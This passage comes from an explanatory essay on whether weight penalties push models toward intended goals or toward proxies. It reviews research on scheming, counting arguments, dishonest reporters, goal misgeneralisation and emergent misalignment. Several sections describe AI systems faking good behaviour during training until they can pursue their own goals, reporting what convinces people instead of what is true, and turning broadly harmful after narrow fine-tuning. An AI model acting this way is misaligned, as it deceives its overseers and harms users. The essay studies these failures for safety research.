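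The maze example also has a drawback, because a general path-finder is a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. They expect simplicity bias to favour such a model because it is a compressed version of the behaviour it produces, and they name "parameter regularization" as one source of that bias. They expect a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers.

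They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. It therefore matters whether "simple" means a short program or a small circuit. A short program can run a long search by repeating a few instructions, but a circuit needs gates for every step. Musat's theorem connects small weights in looped networks to short programs, so penalizing large weights in those networks could encourage search. Jacot's theorem connects a different weight measure to small circuits, so penalizing that measure would discourage search if the conjecture is right. Neither theorem covers ordinary weight decay in today's language models.

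### A simple goal with general reasoning

A model might understand the intended goal but have a different one. Suppose its goal is to get as many gold coins as possible in the long run, and it expects training to alter it if it performs badly. It could then do what its designers want until it no longer has to. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. During training, a schemer behaves just like a model with the intended goal, so Hubinger argues that only inductive bias can determine which of the two training produces.

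*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that simplicity favors the schemer. It divides a model's complexity into that of its world model (what it knows about how things work), its procedure for choosing actions, and its goal. If a schemer and a well-behaved model share the first two, any difference in complexity comes from their goals. A well-behaved model needs a fairly specific goal, which may be complicated. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple one.

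Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but he estimates that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. That overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty in order to fake it. The simpler goal saves only on whatever connects a concept to the model's choices. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights in a trillion.

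This calculation counts weights, whereas an L1 or L2 penalty depends on their size. The penalty for connecting a concept to the model's choices would therefore also depend on how strongly the network already represents that concept. A concept with a signal three times as strong needs a third of the weight, as the proxy did above. A penalty could then favor goals built on strong internal signals, whether or not those goals are simple in any other sense.

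Carlsmith compares the weights a schemer might save with the extra reasoning that scheming takes. If a network performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the schemer uses 0.1 per cent of its sequential computation on that decision. This share is a thousand times the share of weights it might save, which is one millionth. Carlsmith considers the calculation very rough, and there is no agreed way to convert weights into steps. A model that could remember its decision would not have to repeat the reasoning, and one that reasons at length before answering has many more steps available.

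A weight penalty does not depend on how many computational steps a model takes. Hubinger argues that a schemer does not need extra weights to represent what its designers want alongside its own goal, because it can work out what they want from its world model whenever it acts. This takes more computation, which on his account is the main disadvantage of scheming, and a weight penalty does not count it. Carlsmith is less sure, because the machinery for the extra reasoning could itself require more weights.

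Regularization might also change a model's goal after the model has begun to scheme. Hubinger argues that every long-term goal then leads to the same good performance, so training would not change the goal "except for regularization updates". Weight decay would still act on the weights that encode it, but would push them toward a goal that smaller weights can encode, which need not be the intended one. As an argument for simplicity pressure, Carlsmith points out that a schemer behaves well partly to protect its goal. If it expects training to keep simplifying that goal however it behaves, it has less reason to scheme.

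He also doubts the argument because, if simplicity alone determined a model's goal, a model trained entirely on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, provided that was the simplest goal. One can avoid this prediction by assuming that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but the intended goal is prominent in training too, so the same assumption would also favour it.

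### Counting the alternatives

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals, not their simplicity. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives its general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the case of scheming, the argument is that many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for the right reasons, so we should expect a schemer.

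Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to other sums. Yet about 10^430,096,561 rules fit those examples, and virtually all of them fail on other sums, so by counting we should have expected the network to fail too. Networks can learn rules that fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

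Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This is a strong objection to the strict version of the argument, but Carlsmith already distrusted that version. He relies on what he calls a hazy version, which holds that there are so many routes to scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone finds a reason to dismiss it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same hazy reasoning would have made overfitting look likely.

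Readers who commented on the essay defended a weighted count. If one rule takes 20 fewer bits to specify than another in descriptions of a fixed length, the 20 spare bits can take any values, so about a million times as many descriptions contain the shorter rule. Counting descriptions is then the same as preferring short rules, and it favors addition over a memorized list of sums. The parody doesn't apply to this weighted count, but the result now depends on which goals are short, the question that Carlsmith's estimates address.

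Belrose and Pope's second parody is aimed at simplicity. It runs as follows: a network that overfits could compute something trivial outside its training set, such as a constant, while a network that generalizes has to give complicated answers everywhere, so overfitting is simpler and training should prefer it. If "simple" means a short program, however, overfitting is not simpler. The overfitting network has to encode where to stop giving correct sums, and just recording which 992 of the 100 million problems were in a random training set takes about 18,000 bits. A program for addition is far shorter. A schemer needs no such list, because it can work out when to behave well, so this parody does not refute the argument about scheming.

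Their own case against scheming includes an argument from smoothness, the sense of "simple" that an L2 penalty is most likely to affect. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Weight penalties might therefore help, though perhaps this is not a strong reason to think so. Language models already have to respond very differently when someone adds "not" to a sentence, and a faint cue in the input can become a strong signal in later layers.

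Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of a goal as a separate component that training fills in. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots. They argue that evolution didn't have to settle this because it only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that the same is true of training. If they are right, adding up the complexity of a goal and a reasoning procedure makes little sense. But the problem of proxies remains, since a frog will still go hungry in a place full of black dots that are not flies.

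They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less confident. Of the factors in deceptive alignment, it is most uncertain about goal misgeneralization that leads to undesirable long-term goals. It rates this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and the setting in which people use it.

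### When simplicity outweighs the data

In the arguments so far, the training data mostly failed to distinguish the intended rule from its rival. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a simple rival can win even when the data do favor the intended rule. They use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. After n examples, the Bayesian posterior favors the solution with the lowest value of

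nℓ + c ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and c is its local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures complexity. It is lower when a broader region of nearby weight settings does about as well.

Suppose the intended rule has an average loss 0.001 lower than a shortcut's, but a coefficient on ln n that is 50 higher. The shortcut is preferred as long as 50 ln n is greater than 0.001n, which is true up to about 670,000 examples, and the intended rule is preferred beyond that. If the shortcut is a perfect proxy, with the same loss as the intended rule, it is still preferred however large n becomes.

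Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts of this kind in alignment because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions. A model could satisfy thousands of pages of specifications on most training inputs by following a cruder rule. They add that compressing models to fit on phones or robots may make the problem worse, since compression usually gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity.

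The theorem is about Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. The paper cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that it behaves similarly. They studied transformers that learn to fit linear regressions to examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the simpler solution in this case was the one that generalized, so early simplicity was helpful.

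This argument depends little on weight norm. The formula holds for any prior that gives every setting of the weights some probability. A fixed Gaussian prior, which corresponds to an L2 penalty, affects only smaller terms that the formula leaves out. The bias described by the formula could therefore help or harm a model even without a weight penalty.

### Honest reports and human judgements

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a similar problem for honesty. In its example, a security system guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. Its developers train a second model, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" An honest reporter would translate the system's internal information about the diamond into an answer. Another reporter could instead predict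 what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Both give the same answers in training, as long as the people who supply the correct answers are never fooled. If a thief then puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers no and the other answers yes.

Simplicity may be a poor guide because the honest reporter has to translate between the system's concepts and ours. That translation could become more complicated as the system grows more capable and its concepts become stranger, while the model of human judgement that the dishonest reporter uses could stay the same size. A penalty on complexity would then favour the dishonest reporter in the systems that people find hardest to check.

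A reporter that translates what the system knows could instead be simpler than one that predicts human judgement, because human judgement is not simple and a system that already represents the diamond in something like our terms would need very little translation. Carlsmith's point about connecting to existing concepts applies here too, since what matters is how much complexity the reporter adds to what the system already represents. A weight norm would measure this only loosely, because a reporter can use small weights to read off whatever the system represents strongly, whether that is the diamond's location or a prediction of how people will react.

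Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a worse case, in which the people giving feedback sometimes hold false beliefs and reward answers that match them. A model that aims to be convincing then earns more reward than one that tells the truth. A simplicity penalty might help here. In the table above, a strong penalty made the model ignore the one unusual example in a hundred, which was a mistake because that example was informative. If the unusual examples are human errors, the designers would want the model to ignore them. This works only when errors are rare and unsystematic. The three are concerned about errors that recur consistently across many tasks, and a simple rule can fit those.

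### Better planning toward the wrong goal

A penalty that improves generalization might not improve alignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned components. One predicts the outcome of each action, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions make the agent more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if the scores are systematically wrong, that competence also makes it better at reaching outcomes its designers do not want.

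One of Langosco and colleagues' games illustrates such an error. Agents earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Better navigation would have helped them collect more useless keys without correcting the goal.

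A weight penalty acts on both components and could improve either, both or neither. The scoring component is harder to improve in this way, because new situations of the familiar kind test an agent's predictions but, as long as boxes outnumber keys, reveal little about whether it values boxes or keys. Most agents do not have two neatly separated components, and the paper offers this design mainly as an aid to intuition. In a single network, the same weights may serve both purposes, so a penalty that removed a mistaken preference might also remove some of the competence needed to act on a correct one.

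## Tests of trained models under changed conditions

A weight penalty could help a model learn the intended feature or push it toward a proxy. Researchers can find out which by training models with and without the penalty and testing them on cases where the two features predict different labels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this with pictures of birds.

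### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so the background was a proxy feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The researchers divided the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies worst.

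The study compared two training objectives. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the pictures, while group-robust training minimizes the loss of the worst group. Group-robust training gives each group a multiplier that rises while the group's loss is high, so the network takes larger steps on that group's examples. The study trained the same network, ResNet-50, under each objective with the standard L2 penalty (λ = 0.0001) and with one 10,000 times as strong.

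They repeated the comparison on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the proxy was the person's sex. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The strong penalty was λ = 0.1. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new photographs, in per cent.

| Pictures | Objective | Standard L2 | Strong L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 |
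| Birds | Group-robust | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| Celebrities | Ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 |
| Celebrities | Group-robust | 41.1 | 86.7 |

The strong penalty helped only when combined with the group-robust objective. Under ordinary training, it lowered the bird classifier's accuracy on its worst group to far below chance.

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training picture, including the exceptions. The loss was then close to zero for every group, which left little for group-robust training to improve. With the strong penalty, the networks could not fit every training picture. Ordinary training misclassified most of the rare group, because its 56 pictures barely affect the average loss. Worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent, which matches 20 of the 56 pictures. Group-robust training could not lower its loss by neglecting the rare group, and its worst-group training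 accuracy stayed at 97.5 per cent.

The same thing happened in the two-weight example where the proxy flips in one case out of a hundred, and a penalty of λ = 0.1 made the model ignore the flipped cases. Minimizing the larger of the two groups' losses plus the same penalty would instead give weights of (1.82, 0), with zero weight on the proxy.

The problem was hard to see from average accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, the strong penalty raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 94.8 to 95.8 per cent, while worst-group accuracy fell by three points, a drop that could be due to chance. Someone who chose λ by cross-validation on average accuracy would have preferred the strong penalty and missed that the model failed on most blond men.

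Sagawa and colleagues also searched over several penalty strengths and stopping times for the best worst-group accuracy under each objective, so their comparison does not depend on λ = 1.0 being a good choice for ordinary training. The best ordinary classifier reached 63.7 per cent on the birds and 47.8 per cent on the celebrities, against 91.4 and 88.9 per cent for group-robust training. Showing the network each group equally often, a much older method, gave 88.0 and 83.3 per cent. Even a well-chosen penalty therefore did very little without a change in the objective or in how often the network saw the exceptions.

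The group-robust result did not depend on the penalty either. On a third task, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a proxy for contradiction. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on this task, but stopping training early raised the worst-group accuracy of group-robust training from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent. Early stopping also worked on both image datasets. The network had to be kept from fitting every training example, and a weight penalty is one of several ways to do that.

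Small groups still tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, which gave small groups more weight in training. On the bird data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

All of this requires someone to suspect the proxy, label every training example by it, and have some examples in which it fails. Supplementary experiments suggest that the labels can contain some errors. But without any training images of waterbirds on land, there would have been no such group to protect during training.

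### When no example contradicts the proxy

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examines that harder case. Its artificial data contain several features of differing complexity, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. In the simplest feature, one straight cut separates the two classes. In the others, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier made of straight pieces needs five.

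After training, the researchers scrambled some of the features in the test data to see which ones the networks relied on. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones together made no difference, even though they were also reliable cues. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not change it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

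A weight penalty would probably also favor the simpler feature. In the one-input networks that Savarese and colleagues analysed, the smallest possible penalty for representing a function grows with the function's total change in slope. A function that separates alternating bands has to reverse its slope several times, so it incurs a much larger penalty than one that makes a single cut. This preference would help if the designer intended the network to use the simple feature, and hurt otherwise.

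Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) give a more realistic example in *Network Randomization*. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It got 40.3 per cent right, which is worse than guessing, so it had relied at least partly on brightness. To fix this, they passed each picture through an extra layer of random weights, which they redrew at every training step. This layer scrambles colours and textures but leaves shapes recognizable, so brightness no longer predicts the answer reliably. Accuracy rose to 84.4 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent when they turned the pictures grey instead.

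Lee and colleagues did not need to label the pictures by brightness, but they had to assume that colour and texture were the wrong things to learn from. That assumption would be mistaken for a task such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

### New levels of the same game

Weight penalties have a better record when the new situations resemble the old ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game CoinRun to measure this. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for success.) Langosco and colleagues later used a version of this game, in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of every level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on any number of them and test it on others. With one network design, the percentage of levels solved was:

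| Training levels | In training | On new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues then kept the number of training levels at 500 and tried L2 penalties of various strengths. The best penalty, λ = 0.0001, noticeably reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new levels. It reduced the gap more than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They plot the improvement but do not state its size. The gap without a penalty was about 19 points, and increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the score by nearly 16.

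Other changes helped about as much as the L2 penalty or more. An older, shallower network scored 70.5 per cent on new levels after training on 500 levels, ten points below the network in the table. Adding randomness to the agent's actions improved generalization more than the L2 penalty did. Combining L2 with two other regularizers worked only slightly better than using one alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that all three were correcting much the same problem.

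That problem was overfitting. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, with the coin always at the far end, so these scores measure ordinary generalization. An agent that had learned to seek the coin and one that had learned only to go right could both have scored 98 per cent.

### New scenery

Lee and colleagues tested an L2 penalty on CoinRun under a real distribution shift. They trained agents on a single level, then changed only the style of the background. The obstacles and the way to the coin stayed the same. Averaged over three runs, the agents succeeded this often:

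| Training method | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 34.6% |
| Dropout | 100% | 25.3% |
| L2 penalty | 98.3% | 34.1% |
| Random changes to colour | 100% | 43.1% |
| Random layer | 100% | 78.1% |

The penalty had no detectable benefit. Lee and colleagues tested only one strength, λ = 0.0001, which Cobbe and colleagues had found to work best for training on 500 levels. A different strength might work better for training on one level, but the results would have to improve greatly to approach those of the random layer.

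This may be because an L2 penalty in ridge regression is equivalent to small independent errors in the inputs, whereas a new background changes thousands of pixels at once, by large amounts and in a coordinated way. The random layer produces changes more like those of a new background, so the agent learns to ignore such changes.

Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in a three-dimensional maze, where an agent collects objects for points. Agents trained in one version of the maze scored 55 on average in new versions. Training in 16 differently decorated versions raised that average to 218, while training in only one version with the random layer raised it to 358.

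Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, report a more favourable result. Some Atari games have several modes, which are similar but not identical versions of the game. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents in one mode and tested them in others. They found that L2 penalties and dropout helped the agents learn more general features, which the agents could reuse to learn a similar task with much less training. Part of the benefit is therefore in how well a model adapts to further training, much as Han and colleagues later found for language models. This is a weaker claim than that a penalized agent behaves well in a new setting without further training.

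### Moving the coin

None of those changes separated the coin from the end of the level. Overfitting does not explain why Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin when it was moved. The agents had trained on 100,000 levels, and in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments the gap between performance on training levels and new levels had nearly closed at 16,000. The agents also still got through the new levels competently. A penalty that works by closing that gap would therefore have had little to correct.

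Langosco and colleagues trained with Adam and list no weight penalty among their settings, so their experiments do not show what effect one would have had. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Their agents then found coins anywhere in the level, including parts where no coin had appeared in training.

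The proxy was harder to remove in a maze task, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. In the original training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around that corner. Larger regions reduced the agents' reliance on location, but it persisted until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

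These results are easy to misread without a baseline. *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper on the same failure, reports that an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The baseline is high because coins often lie on the way to the end. The paper notes that the small difference could come entirely from the ordinary agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way. The paper's remedy was to let an agent continue learning in levels with moved coins, without telling it which outcomes earned a reward there.

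One agent can contain two different proxies. The agents in these experiments have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and both build on the same network for processing images. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall, but when they made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times that it got there. The same levels and rewards had trained the critic to give the wall a high value and the actor to keep going right. A penalty on the weights they share would affect both, but it is hard to predict whether it would bring either proxy closer to the goal of reaching the coin.

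It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it was following colour, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents mostly followed shape.

Researchers could easily add Cobbe and colleagues' L2 penalty to this experiment and vary both its strength and the share of levels with moved coins. If agents behave like the bird classifiers, a strong penalty would make a small share of moved coins less effective at changing their goal, because the agents would keep a simpler rule that fails on the rare levels. But agents may not behave like classifiers. Classifiers given ordinary training misclassified most blond men despite seeing over a thousand examples, close to 1 per cent of the data, while moving the coin in 2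 per cent of levels was enough to change the agents' goal substantially.

### Fine-tuning that spreads to unrelated behaviour

Language models can generalize too broadly as well as too narrowly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

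Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to prevent the spread during fine-tuning. Their concern was companies that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Such a company wants the model to learn whatever the customer's data teach, without becoming harmful in general. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples of each, and compared several defences:

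- An output penalty charges the model for giving different probabilities to the next token than the original model would. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence.
- An activation penalty charges it for the squared distance between its internal signals and those of the original model.
- Steering adds a pattern associated with "evil" answers to the model's internal signals during fine-tuning. Since the pattern is already there, the weights have less reason to change in that direction, and the researchers remove it afterwards.
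- Prompting follows the same idea in words. During fine-tuning, the model's instructions call it an evil, malicious assistant.
- Added data mixes harmless instructions and answers into the training set, here equal to 5 per cent of its size.

In one version of the last method, Kaczér and colleagues selected the added data using models they had already made broadly misaligned on other subjects. They chose harmless answers that were much less probable under those models than under the original model. A model that turns generally malicious does badly on these answers, so including them in training penalizes that change. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent.

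To measure the spread, the researchers asked eight general questions, each in three formats, and had another model judge the answers. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four subjects. The last column tests harmless learning by having the model simplify algebraic expressions in which the arithmetic signs had exchanged meanings. Its figures are for the easiest version with exchanged signs.

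| Defence | Harmful, general questions | Harmful, trained subject | Algebra correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.0 |
| Output penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 |
| Steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 34.9 |
| Prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Added data, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
| Added data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 |

(Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the second column as a success, because it means that the model still learned what the customer's data taught.)

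The output penalty nearly stopped the spread, but it also prevented the model from learning the new meanings of the signs. On questions in Faroese, though, a language the model hardly knew, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty than without. Steering was the most effective at stopping the spread, but it weakened learning in three of the four subjects. When Kaczér and colleagues used steering while training a smaller model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 66 per cent to 38 per cent, whereas without steering it rose to 91 per cent.

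They judged selected data the best method overall, since it nearly stopped the spread without these drawbacks. The figures in the table come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The advantage of selected data was also less clear in a model with 32 billion weights. Adding 5 per cent of selected data reduced that model's harmful answers to general questions from 30.3 to 4.5 per cent, while the same amount of random data reduced them to 5.2 per cent. Selected data had a clearer advantage when they added ten times as much.

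The added data had roughly the same effect on the language model as the moved coins had on the agents. In both cases, training did not penalize the unwanted way of generalizing until it included a small number of new examples.

### What this implies for a weight penalty

None of these defences is a weight penalty. The activation penalty is the most similar, because it also sums squares, but it penalizes changes in the model's activations, and small changes in the weights can produce large changes in the activations. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about L2 penalties on weights. It may not be strong evidence against penalizing activations either. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1.0 and saw hardly any difference in what the model learned or how far it spread, which is what would happen if even the strongest setting was too weak to matter.

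Their runs included weight decay at a fixed strength of 0.01, but it was too weak to matter, as in Han and colleagues' safety fine-tuning. It would shrink a weight by at most 0.03 per cent over the whole run.

The decay also pulled the model toward its original state, which is unusual. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose effect is added to that of the originals. Shrinking the additional weights to zero would restore the original model, so strong decay in this setting would favor small changes to that model, without the damage to earlier learning that comes from shrinking all the weights.

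Whether such a preference would help depends on why the harm spreads. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Anna Soligo and others reported in 2026 that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming harmful in one subject only. Broad harmfulness would therefore receive a smaller weight penalty, as the larger proxy did in the two-weight example. If both solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, and the narrow one needs a change with twice the squared length, every λ above zero favours the broad one, until λ is so large that the model learns neither. The same tendency could be useful if the fine-tuning data showed good behaviour, since the penalty would favour good behaviour in general over good behaviour in one subject.

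Another explanation is that the model forgets some of its earlier safety training. Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless code also raised the share of harmful answers, from 0.08 to 1.34 per cent, compared with 4.01 per cent for the insecure code. To the extent that forgetting causes the harm, a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values should reduce it. Both explanations could be partly right, but they imply opposite effects for a mild penalty.

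A fair test would need to distinguish a change in how the model generalizes from a reduction in how much it learns. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases a model became more broadly misaligned as its loss on the narrow training data fell. They then fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under many different learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a solution that fitted the data equally well but generalized less beyond it. They found none with a meaningful advantage, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked the models more questions.

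This makes it easy for a penalty to look better than it is. The output penalty, for example, also cut harmful answers in the trained subject by nearly half, so part of its success may have come from the model learning less. To isolate the effect of weight decay, researchers could fine-tune the same model with several strengths of decay, compare the results at equal training loss, and ask both general questions and questions on the trained subject. In their safety fine-tuning test, Han and colleagues compared strengths of decay in pretraining, but they did not check for this kind of spread.

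The same design would work for a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and supplies the reward for training other models. Researchers would train it at several strengths of weight decay on data in which better answers also tend to be longer, then test it on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. For a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal signals whether a statement is true, the test set would contain true statements that most people disbelieve. As with the birds, the average score on familiar examples could improve while the score on these test cases got worse, so researchers would have to report the two scores separately.
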